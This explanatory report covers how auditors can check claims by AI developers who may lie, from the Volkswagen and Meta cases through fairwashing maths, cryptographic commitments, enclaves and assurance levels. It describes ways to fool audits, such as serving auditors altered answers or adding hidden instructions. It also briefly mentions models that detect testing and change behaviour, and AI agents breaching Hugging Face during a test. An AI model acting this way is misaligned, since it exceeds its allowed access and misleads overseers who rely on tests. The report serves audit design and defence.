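# Auditing AI Developers Who May Deceive the Auditor

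## Auditing a developer who may deceive

In an AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system, and often the company behind it, and reports what other people can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures something, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing it used in training. The developer is the party that built or runs the system and makes claims about it, and the auditor is the party that checks those claims. Cryptographers, whose methods come up often in this field, call them the prover and the verifier.

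An auditor can trust the developer's claims that the model under test is the one customers use, that the training records are complete, and that nobody prepared the system specially for the audit. An audit can also be designed to give the right result even if the developer lies about all of this, but that is much harder. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" and consider the levels that would rule out serious deception not yet feasible. Two cases from outside AI safety show why people would want audits that can withstand deception.

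### Volkswagen and Meta

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They found that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still build a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test. The standard laboratory test runs a car on rollers through a public, fixed sequence of speeds, which the software could detect. The software kept the emission controls working during the test so that the car passed, but cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives this account and puts the number of such cars in the United States at about 590,000. In 2014 the engineers improved the software's ability to distinguish the test from normal driving by having it use the angle of the steering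 wheel.

The discrepancy came to light in March 2014, when West Virginia University published results from cars driven on ordinary roads that did not match the laboratory figures. Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the difference in more and more detail, and for over 18 months its employees replied with data and presentations that attributed it to innocent mechanical faults. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen for software that cheats emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* records that the company pleaded guilty to three felonies.

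The Meta case is more ambiguous. Reuters reported it from internal documents on 31 December 2025, in an article that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of Facebook and Instagram advertisements for scams, as a simple test of how well the company was tackling them. Meta feared that the regulators would soon force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find the scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what looked fraudulent. According to one memo, the searches found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were declining, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic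 what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it disingenuous to see anything misleading in this, since the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point as far as it goes. Volkswagen's cars polluted as much as ever, while some Japanese users really did see fewer scams. But the regulators were using their searches as a sample, from which they meant to judge all the advertising they had not looked at, and once Meta had cleaned up around the sample it no longer resembled the rest. The search results would have lost their value as evidence even if everyone at Meta had acted in good faith. (The European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026, which Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports, concerns its handling of scam advertisements in general.)

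### Error, deceit and the threat model

A cooperative developer can still make mistakes, such as handing over an out-of-date file, misconfiguring a test or interpreting its own results too favorably. These mistakes don't depend on where the auditor is looking, so spot checks tend to find them, and the developer helps to explain anything that looks odd. An adversarial developer is one that the auditor assumes is willing to deceive whenever it would benefit. It can put false statements where nobody will check, or improve only the part that somebody will check, as Meta did with its clean-up. Asking the same source more questions may then only produce more misleading answers, which is roughly what happened to the regulators during their 18 months with Volkswagen.

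Treating a developer as adversarial is a choice about how to design the audit, not an accusation. No audit works against an opponent who can do anything, so the auditor also needs a threat model, which is a description of what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and of what the auditor trusts.

*IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for checking companies that run language models for paying customers, is unusually clear about what it assumes of a dishonest company. The company wants to save money or bill for more than it delivered, and it may swap in a cheaper model. The scheme assumes that the company cannot tell the auditor's questions from a customer's and that, if it cheats, it cheats on at least 10% of queries. The chance of catching it depends heavily on that last assumption. If checking a dishonest answer always exposed it, thirty random checks would miss a company that cheats on 10% of its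 queries about 4% of the time (0.9^30), but would miss one that cheats on 0.1% of them about 97% of the time. The scheme also assumes that the company would not pay extra to deceive, which is reasonable for a seller cutting costs but much less so for a developer with a dangerous capability to hide.

The opponents a threat model excludes deserve as much attention as those it includes. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers an opponent who knows the auditor's scoring rule and wants to pass an audit on one model while serving another. It excludes an opponent who retrains the whole model to fit the published test, and a reader who misses this exclusion will overestimate the strength of the result.

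### The case against assuming truthful answers

Researchers who design audits have mostly assumed that the system answers truthfully. In *Fade to grey*, a short opinion piece, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue that they should stop assuming this. They start with the black-box audit, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Such an audit needs a great many queries to establish anything firmly. Its one advantage is that the same method works on any system, whatever is inside.

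The auditor wants an accurate measurement and the operator wants a profitable model, and these aims often conflict. An operator can manipulate the audit so that a discriminatory model passes a fairness test, which is called "fairwashing". Le Merrer and Tredan collect several discouraging results. Fukuchi and colleagues showed that an operator asked for a representative sample of its data can supply a doctored one that looks fair. The auditor cannot tell it from a genuine sample, even if the auditor knows the true distribution of the data. Yan and Zhang restored some guarantees by having the operator declare the general kind of model it uses, so that earlier answers limit what the model can do later. But Godinot and colleagues found in 2024 that this fails in practice for models with very many adjustable parameters, which can match all their earlier answers to the auditor and still behave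 as the operator likes on other inputs.

An obvious response is to give the auditor more access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and the alternative is white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's internals. Le Merrer and Tredan agree that auditors need to know more, but they point out that methods relying on a model's internals have to be rebuilt for each model, and that the operator can lie about every additional fact the auditor uses. For example, an auditor may choose questions that are efficient for a simple decision tree because the operator says it uses one. If the operator uses something else, the result is worthless. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore recommend a "grey" box, in which the audit makes as few assumptions about the internals as possible and each one is backed by outside enforcement,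 such as a legal right to the data on the operator's servers.

Most of this evidence comes from fairness audits of classifiers, programs that sort people or posts into two groups. Applying it to large language models is an inference, but it seems a safe one because the problem arises in models with many parameters, and language models have far more. The remedy is weaker. Regulators had legal power over Volkswagen but still did not get truthful answers; a measurement the company did not control exposed the discrepancy. A right to inspect a server is better than a right to ask questions, but the auditor still has to establish that the files on it are the ones in use.

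### What a developer can misstate

The most direct lie is to give the auditor a different output from the one an ordinary user would get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Meta case as its motivating example, considers an auditor who compares how often a model approves people from two groups of 200. Each altered answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so altering only two answers can hide a gap of one point.

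A developer can also give the auditor real outputs from a different model than the one it claims to be running. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the published results for the company's Llama 4 language model "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. A developer can also keep the advertised model but run it with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation. *IMMACULATE* covers that substitution too.

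An auditor may also need to check the training history, including which data the developer used, how much computing the run took, and whether a safety step took place. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these contain no readable record of how they were produced. If a developer says it removed medical records before training, the evidence is usually a log that the developer wrote.

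A developer can deceive an auditor by manipulating the conditions of a test, even when the model and its answers are real. Volkswagen cheated this way. An AI developer could insert extra instructions before the auditor's question, or run a safety filter only during the audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), on AI systems that score funding applications, lists the case of an operator who gives the model an altered version of the application, so that the model works correctly but on the wrong text.

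Last, a developer can stay silent about other models. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. An audit of public products can miss such a model, although this case is not an example of deceit, because OpenAI disclosed the model in its own report on the incident.

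Preventing one of these lies does not prevent the others. A developer could prove perfectly that a certain model gave a certain answer while lying about how that model was trained and hiding a second model in another building.

A deceptive developer is also a different problem from a deceptive model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes "evaluation awareness", the ability of some models to notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An honest developer's model can do this too, so measures that make a developer's statements trustworthy will not by themselves prevent it.

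### Checking what the auditor may not see

Many of these lies would be harder to tell if developers handed over their weights, data and records, but developers have reasons not to, some of them good. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the need to protect trade secrets and personal information, and note that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model. Brundage and colleagues add that some safety details would help criminals if they became public. Secrecy also protects the purpose of the grant-scoring system, because applicants who knew exactly how the model behaved could tailor their applications to it.

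Auditors get limited access even after serious incidents. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Confidentiality agreements are the traditional answer, and Brundage and colleagues want more use of them, with a few auditors reading sensitive material on the company's premises. This lets the auditor see more but doesn't establish that the material is genuine. The auditor must also keep the test questions secret, since a developer who learns them can do what Meta did. Each side therefore needs to convince the other of something while withholding the material that would ordinarily prove it. A few tools from cryptography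 and hardware design make this partly possible.

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data without revealing them. For example, a developer might send the auditor the hash of its weights on Monday, before the auditor chooses test questions on Tuesday. If the developer swaps in a better-behaved model on Wednesday, the hash of the new weights will not match Monday's. When an outsider could guess the data, such as a yes or a no, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise the auditor could hash both possibilities and compare. The commitment does not establish that customers are using the committed weights.

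Somebody must have the weights to compare them with the string. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this requirement by showing that a stated computation was correct while revealing nothing else about the private data. In the standard toy example, a developer claims to a colour-blind auditor that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The auditor hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A developer who can see a difference is right every time. If the balls were identical, the developer could only guess, and would answer correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. The auditor ends up convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. In an AI audit, the claim might be that the weights behind Monday's commitment produce this answer to this question.

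The same game illustrates two properties that any such check should have. *Completeness* means that an honest developer with a true claim passes, as the one who sees the colours always does. *Soundness* means that a false claim passes only with a very small, stated probability, here one in a million. Soundness applies only to the claim as worded, which may not be the claim the public cares about.

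A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. A developer could load encrypted weights into one, an auditor could load secret test questions, and only the score would come out.

The auditor needs some assurance that the developer is running the agreed program and has not replaced it with one that always prints a good score. *Attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running, can provide this. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign the hash of the program it has loaded. The auditor then compares that hash with the hash of the agreed test program. This requires trusting the manufacturer, which Godinot and colleagues give as a reason the approach will not suit every regulator. Zero-knowledge proofs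 avoid this dependence, but they can require a great deal of extra computing.

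## How much deceit to assume

Protection against deceit takes money, time and access to secrets, so someone has to decide how much an audit needs. An inspector checking a treaty between rival powers might need protection against a government that tampers with chips, but an auditor of a customer-service chatbot does not. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to help with this decision. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, what they can see, and what they still have to take on trust.

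### Four levels of assurance

The estimates of time, cost and readiness date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now, with early pilots done |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods |
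| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

The last two levels share a single cost range even though level 4 needs tools that are not ready, which is a reason not to rely on that range.

At level 1, the auditor has black-box access to several versions of one system, can switch its safety filters on and off, and can read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The company provides an organization chart, some documents and written statements about how it trained the model, and the auditor interviews a few key people. A few weeks of this work can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect, safeguards that fail in basic ways, and glaring gaps between the company's policies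 and its paperwork. It can't reveal abilities that take skill to draw out, a written policy that nobody follows, or an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues say it will also miss "any intentional concealment", because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

A level 2 audit covers more of the company. The auditors get partial access to the internals of several systems, samples of the training logs and data, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. They can remove every safeguard to see how the model behaves without them. They rerun some of the company's own tests, ask staff in several departments how decisions really happen, and compare a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the model customers use. This gives them a good chance of finding sloppy practice, ignored policies and test results the company picked because they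 looked good. But they still assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them, much as Japan's regulators did with Meta's advertisements. A sophisticated fraud or a secret training run would probably get past a level 2 audit.

The two lower levels therefore target mistakes, and auditors look for lies only at level 3. At that level they stay for years, see inside every model, read internal messages about safety, and may investigate whatever worries them. Automated systems continuously watch the company's models and computing. The company backs its records with cryptographic evidence, including *proof of training*, evidence that particular weights resulted from a declared procedure on declared data. Brundage and colleagues expect these measures to expose most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs if computing is accounted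 for well enough.

A level 3 audit still depends on trust in the monitoring, the supply chain that delivered the hardware, and the honesty and competence of at least one auditor. A developer who has corrupted the monitoring software could show auditors years of clean records. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the developer to exploit every opportunity would not rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes were very high.

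Level 4 is the only level at which the auditors assume a well-funded opponent who cheats wherever cheating might work. Several independent teams inspect the company at short notice, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, offer bounties to whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing, and have specialists attack the audit's own systems. Such an audit should catch even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. An evasion technique that nobody had thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat the auditors.

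A single scale combines how much an audit covers with how little it relies on the developer's honesty, but these can vary separately. For example, if a developer commits to its weights and then proves how the committed model answered one question, the proof holds even if the developer habitually lies. That proof would not amount to a level 1 audit, because it establishes so little about the company. But an auditor who lacks the resources for level 4 can still avoid relying on the developer's word for the few claims that matter most.

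### Twelve opponents

Brundage and colleagues describe one company under increasing suspicion, whereas *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers different opponents. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use after training. Six are for monitoring (for example, counting the computation each query takes), seven for verifying claims, and seven for enforcing rules (for example, filtering a model's output). For fifteen of the twenty, a major vendor already runs the underlying technology in production.

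That number is less encouraging than it sounds if the developer is lying to the auditor. One of the fifteen is reporting test results. All four vendors that Ansari examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) do this, but none provides results that an outsider could check cryptographically. The methods this auditor would most want are further off. Ansari puts enclave attestation of a model's answers in a category that needs roughly two to three more years, and zero-knowledge proofs of those answers in one that needs five to ten.

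Ansari then rates each mechanism against twelve opponents, one for each combination of three capability tiers and four roles. The roles are the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and the fine-tuner, who retrains a finished model to change how it behaves. Each of the 240 ratings is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The table counts the mechanisms that Ansari rates adequate against users and deployers.

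| Opponent's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (state-level) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The mechanisms work best against a customer with few resources who misuses the product, the case several of their designers had in mind. They work badly against a deployer because the deployer operates most of them. A state that runs a model in its own data centers can leave out the filters and the logging, and seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against it.

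Ansari gives the other three partial credit. Enclave attestation and cryptographic signatures on a model's calls to outside tools keep some value because even a state would have to compromise the vendor's keys or attestation system to get around them. Ansari argues that limits on the number of queries also help, because a deployer must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That argument is not convincing for a state that wants the model for its own use.

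An auditor can learn little from the matrix about a dishonest developer. Forty-five of the sixty ratings for that role are "not applicable", because a developer does its work before any of these mechanisms takes effect. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains and runs its models, so its auditor has to treat it as both developer and deployer.

These ratings are also the judgments of one person, Ansari. A second rater independently re-rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With only seven items, neither figure means much, and Ansari warns against reading too much into them. The check also covered only readiness, which is easier to judge than how well a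 mechanism would work against a new opponent.

The matrix is also odd in at least one place, where it lists enclave attestation as adequate against a medium-capability deployer but not against a weaker one. But the result for state-level deployers doesn't depend on such details, since it follows mostly from who operates the controls.

### Who controls what, and from when

Ansari's discussion of fine-tuning shows why a threat model has to specify what the opponent controls. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who controls the weights can train the refusals away. A rule in the surrounding software, such as one that makes the model get permission before it runs code, can survive retraining unless the same person also controls that software. A separate filter on the platform can survive both retraining and changes to the software, unless the opponent runs the platform.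 How robust the safeguards are therefore depends on whether the opponent controls the weights, the software or the platform, and a developer with its own data center may control all three.

An audit's threat model should specify who controls the weights, the hardware and the code, and when each can no longer be changed unnoticed. Suppose a developer claims that its model scored 5% on a secret test of dangerous knowledge. If the developer commits to the weights before it sees the questions, it can't retrain the model to fail them. But if it can still change the code, it can add an instruction to feign ignorance, and the committed weights will produce a genuine but misleading 5%. If the auditor locks the code too but the developer owns the machine, the developer might alter the score after the program computes it. An enclave should prevent that, provided the chip was sound on delivery and nobody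 physically attacks it.

The auditor has to ask questions that the developer can't predict, and ask them only after the developer has committed to the weights and code. A developer who can guess the questions beforehand can fit the weights and code to them before committing.

An audit's conclusions also need an end date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change its standing instructions to a model, its filters, or the routing that decides which model serves which user, without changing the weights. It might do this only for some users or at certain times of day. They call this configuration drift, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. A deceptive developer could make the same changes deliberately the day after the audit. The auditor's conclusions therefore cover the weights, hardware and code only for the period in which somebody was checking that they stayed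 fixed.

### If the developer can break the cryptography

Most of the cryptographic methods in this field assume a limit on the developer's computing power. A hash commitment needs this assumption because there are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, and a developer with enough computing power could find two that do. The game with the two colored balls did not need it, since no amount of computing would help a developer guess the auditor's coin toss. Cryptographers sometimes reserve the word "proof" for systems that are sound against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and call the rest "arguments". The compact zero-knowledge proofs that people propose for AI are generally arguments in this sense.

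Designers usually assume that the developer can do no better than the best published attack. AI systems made that assumption harder to defend in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reported that in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old encryption and signature scheme.

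Neither result does much direct damage to audits. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. A new audit scheme would have no good reason to use 1024-bit RSA.

More serious news came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

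Outsiders have been trying to work out what broke. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the American government's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects used in much of today's encryption and many zero-knowledge proofs. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA is affected too. But *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the view that RSA is unaffected.

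On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). This is the public finding that comes closest to AI audits. Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people move cryptocurrency privately. Those proofs depend on an elliptic curve called BN254, so BN254 is probably the weak point, though this is an inference.

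Cryptographers already had doubts about this curve. They measure security in bits, where *n* bits means the best known attack takes about 2^*n* steps. Many software libraries adopted BN254 as a 128-bit curve, but the internet draft *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) puts it at no more than 100 bits. At 100 bits, an attack takes about 270 million (2^28) times fewer steps than those libraries intended. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, a note in the security firm's review of a client's software, estimates 102 bits and explains that proofs built on the curve are no stronger than the curve.

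As far as is publicly known, none of these findings has broken an AI audit scheme. If a scheme relied on a broken curve, the auditor's software could accept proofs of false statements. Attestation has the same weakness when the chip signs with an elliptic-curve key, as many chips do. Hash commitments look safer, because one of the NIST standards that the companies call unaffected relies only on hash functions for its security. Some zero-knowledge proofs also rely only on hash functions.

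Forgery is less worrying than eavesdropping in one way. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them after a breakthrough, but a forged proof has to fool the auditor when it arrives. A later breakthrough therefore doesn't invalidate a proof that the auditor received and dated before anyone could forge one. But it is hard to know when forgery became possible. Researchers at two of the companies that auditors most want to examine used unreleased models to find these weaknesses before the public knew about them. Nothing suggests that either company would use the findings to deceive an auditor, and both say they reported them promptly to the American government. But an auditor can no longer assume that a leading AI developer knows only the published attacks.

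The practical response is to prefer post-quantum or hash-based methods, leave a wide margin of security, and build the audit so that someone can replace an algorithm without redesigning the rest. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws a similar lesson for computer security in general, that being able to switch algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

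### Whether to assume the worst

Many failures probably involve no deceit, which is one reason not to plan for a master deceiver. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company, all of which can happen when everyone is honest. The auditors may examine the well-behaved public model and overlook a riskier internal one. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, or a company may protect its public product well and the stored weights badly. A flawless zero-knowledge proof about the public model would catch none of these problems, whereas a few more interviews might. An auditor who spends a fixed budget on cryptography could become worse at finding ordinary problems.

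Nobody has good figures for how often AI developers are negligent or how often they lie. The lack of proven deceit in past audits is weak evidence that developers are honest. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1, and auditors working at that level could not expect to detect deceit.

A suspicious auditor can also lose the developer's help. A cooperative company fixes problems before the report comes out and mentions things the auditor would not have thought to ask about. Staff who face surprise inspections and bounties for informers may volunteer less. In many places the company can also refuse an audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal mandate to do so.

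Monitoring a developer also burdens other people. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it remains unsettled whether privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful. Giving several audit teams full access also increases the number of people who could leak the weights, and Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related secrets stolen.

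These are good reasons, but they assume that the developer's honesty is fixed and the auditor only has to estimate it. A developer can decide how to behave after learning how the audit works. Volkswagen's engineers knew the test sequence and wrote software around it. If an audit is known to catch only mistakes, a developer with something to hide knows that hiding it is fairly safe. A good record under lenient audits is therefore weak evidence of how the same company would behave when honesty would hurt it. For now, the rules rely heavily on trust. Ansari's paper on hardware finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own computing figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

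How strict an audit should be depends heavily on the stakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a stricter audit costs an extra $3 million a year and would catch half of the deceptions that a level 2 audit misses. If there is a 1% chance that the developer is hiding something serious in a given year, the stricter audit is worth its price when an undetected deception would do more than $600 million of damage ($3 million divided by 0.01 × 0.5). These inputs are made up, and changing them can move the threshold a lot. A 0.1% chance of deception would raise it to $6 billion, and a 10% chance would lower it to $60 million. But the stakes vary even more. A chatbot that recommends films is unlikely to do even $60 million of damage, while a biological weapon that a model helped someone build could do far more than $6 billion.

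Auditors can also choose from many assumptions between trusting a developer and expecting the worst. Ansari's hardware paper argues that governments should aim for chips that show when somebody has tampered with them, like the seals international nuclear inspectors use, rather than hold out for chips that nobody can tamper with. A determined state might still cheat, but it would run a real risk of getting caught.

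Some precautions take almost no effort, such as having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor draws the questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to borrow another from financial auditing and draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This makes refusal less attractive and requires no new technology. These precautions are worth taking even with a developer everybody trusts. For the leading developers, a broad level 2 audit with strict checks on the few claims that would be most profitable to fake looks like a better use of money than waiting until level 4 is ready.

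## Audits that can only ask the model questions

Audits with only black-box access are the easiest to arrange. Researchers who study whether a dishonest developer can pass such an audit treat it as a game, usually with fairness as the example because the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications. The auditor sends it applications from two groups and compares the approval rates. The difference is the *demographic parity gap*, so if the model approves 60% of the men and 52% of the women, the gap is 0.08. The developer passes if the gap is no larger than an agreed tolerance. In the hardest case for the auditor, the developer knows the tolerance, sees all the questions at once and recognizes them as the audit. It then chooses which answers to send the auditor, while its customers keep getting the model's real ones. This is plausible because regulators generally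 have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

Demographic parity is a crude measure of fairness because it ignores whether applicants could repay. That also makes it the easiest measure to fake, since the developer only has to equalize approval rates across groups.

### How few answers a developer has to change

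Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, and leaves the other group's rate alone. A single change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group. If *d* is the true gap, *ε* the tolerance and *n*_min the size of the smaller group, the number of answers *m* that the developer must change satisfies

*m* ≥ (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*_min

rounded up to a whole number. Godinot and colleagues prove this in their August 2026 paper on oblivious audits. For the earlier example of 400 questions split evenly, with a gap 0.01 above the tolerance, this gives 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes.

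Cheating is easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the minority, each change moves the minority's rate by 2.5 points, so hiding a ten-point excess takes 4 changes instead of 20.

A bigger audit helps less than one might expect. With 4,000 balanced questions, the developer has to change 20 answers, which is still only 0.5% of them. The auditor gets a more precise measurement, but only of what the developer chooses to show.

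The auditor also cannot find the changes by studying the answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the developer's audit interface is the only source, any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold is undetectable, because a model that really was fair could have given the same answers.

### Questions with known answers

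The auditor can get around this by mixing in *verification queries*, also called canaries, whose honest answers it already knows. Suppose the auditor hides *k* of them among *n* questions and the developer changes *m* answers. Each verification query has an *m*/*n* chance of being one the developer changes. The developer may recognize some of them and answer those honestly, so Godinot and colleagues multiply by *q*, the probability that a verification query goes unnoticed. The developer gets past one query with probability 1 − *qm*/*n*, and past all *k* with that number raised to the power *k*. The auditor therefore detects the manipulation with probability

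1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

For an audit of 400 questions, this gives the following chances of detection.

| Answers changed (*m*) | Chance of going unnoticed (*q*) | 10 verification queries | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 22% | 72% | 92% |

The formula treats the verification queries as independent draws, which slightly understates the auditor's chances. An exact count for two changes and 50 verification queries gives a 23.5% chance. Even by the exact count, an auditor who wanted to be 95% sure of catching two changes would have to know the honest answers to more than 300 of the 400 questions already, so asking them would add little.

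When the groups are balanced, a developer who changes two answers hides only one point of unfairness, so missing it may not matter much. Imbalance is more worrying because a developer can hide ten points by changing four answers when the minority has only 40 members, and 50 perfect verification queries would fail to detect this about 60% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers by paying people to label the questions or by asking the developer's public service. Human labels give the correct answer, which may not be the model's answer. Even if the developer is honest, a model that is right 85% of the time would disagree with about seven or eight of 50 correct labels, so one mismatch doesn't prove deception. Asking the public service as an ordinary customer gives the model's own answer, as long as the developer doesn't recognize the auditor there too.

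During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers made this kind of comparison and found that the data TikTok supplied through its official interface differed from what the public saw. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues worked out how to make the comparison when the two sources don't line up exactly. They simulated a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 and gives women a favorable answer at 24% of the rate for men, below the legal threshold of 80% they used. The simulated developer made the audit interface look fair by changing 32% of the women's negative answers to positive. The public interface had no field for gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time, at a 5% risk of accusing an honest developer.

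The auditor must measure that 94.2% from independent data, such as a census. If the developer supplies the figure, it can understate how accurate the guesses are, and its own changes will then look like guessing errors.

### What the auditor knows beforehand

Human labels are more useful if the auditor counts mistakes instead of reacting to a single one. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues use this idea in their 2025 method. They define an auditor's *prior* as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to encounter. With a labeled dataset, the prior is every model whose error rate on the dataset is below some threshold. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair and whether their error rate is below the threshold. A developer who alters answers to make them look fair will often make them less accurate, and may fail the second check.

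A public prior does not help the auditor. A developer who has the labels and knows the threshold can look for a set of answers that passes as both fair and believable. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know in advance that no believable model was fair and would have no reason to hold the audit. This argument applies to any benchmark the developer can download.

If the labels are private, the developer has to guess which answers will look believable. Its best plan is to make its model's answers fair by changing as few of them as possible. The believable sets of answers form a ball centered on the auditor's labels, with the permitted error as its radius, and the fair sets form a flat surface that cuts through the ball. If the surface passes through the center, the labels themselves are perfectly fair, so making the answers fair moves them closer to the labels and the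 auditor has no chance of noticing. If the surface only touches the edge of the ball, detection is certain. Between these extremes, the chance of detection depends on the number of questions and on the ratio of the surface's distance from the center to the ball's radius. The calculation treats every believable model as equally likely, since the auditor has no better information.

A private prior therefore works best where the correct answers themselves show a gap between the groups, which won't be true of every task.

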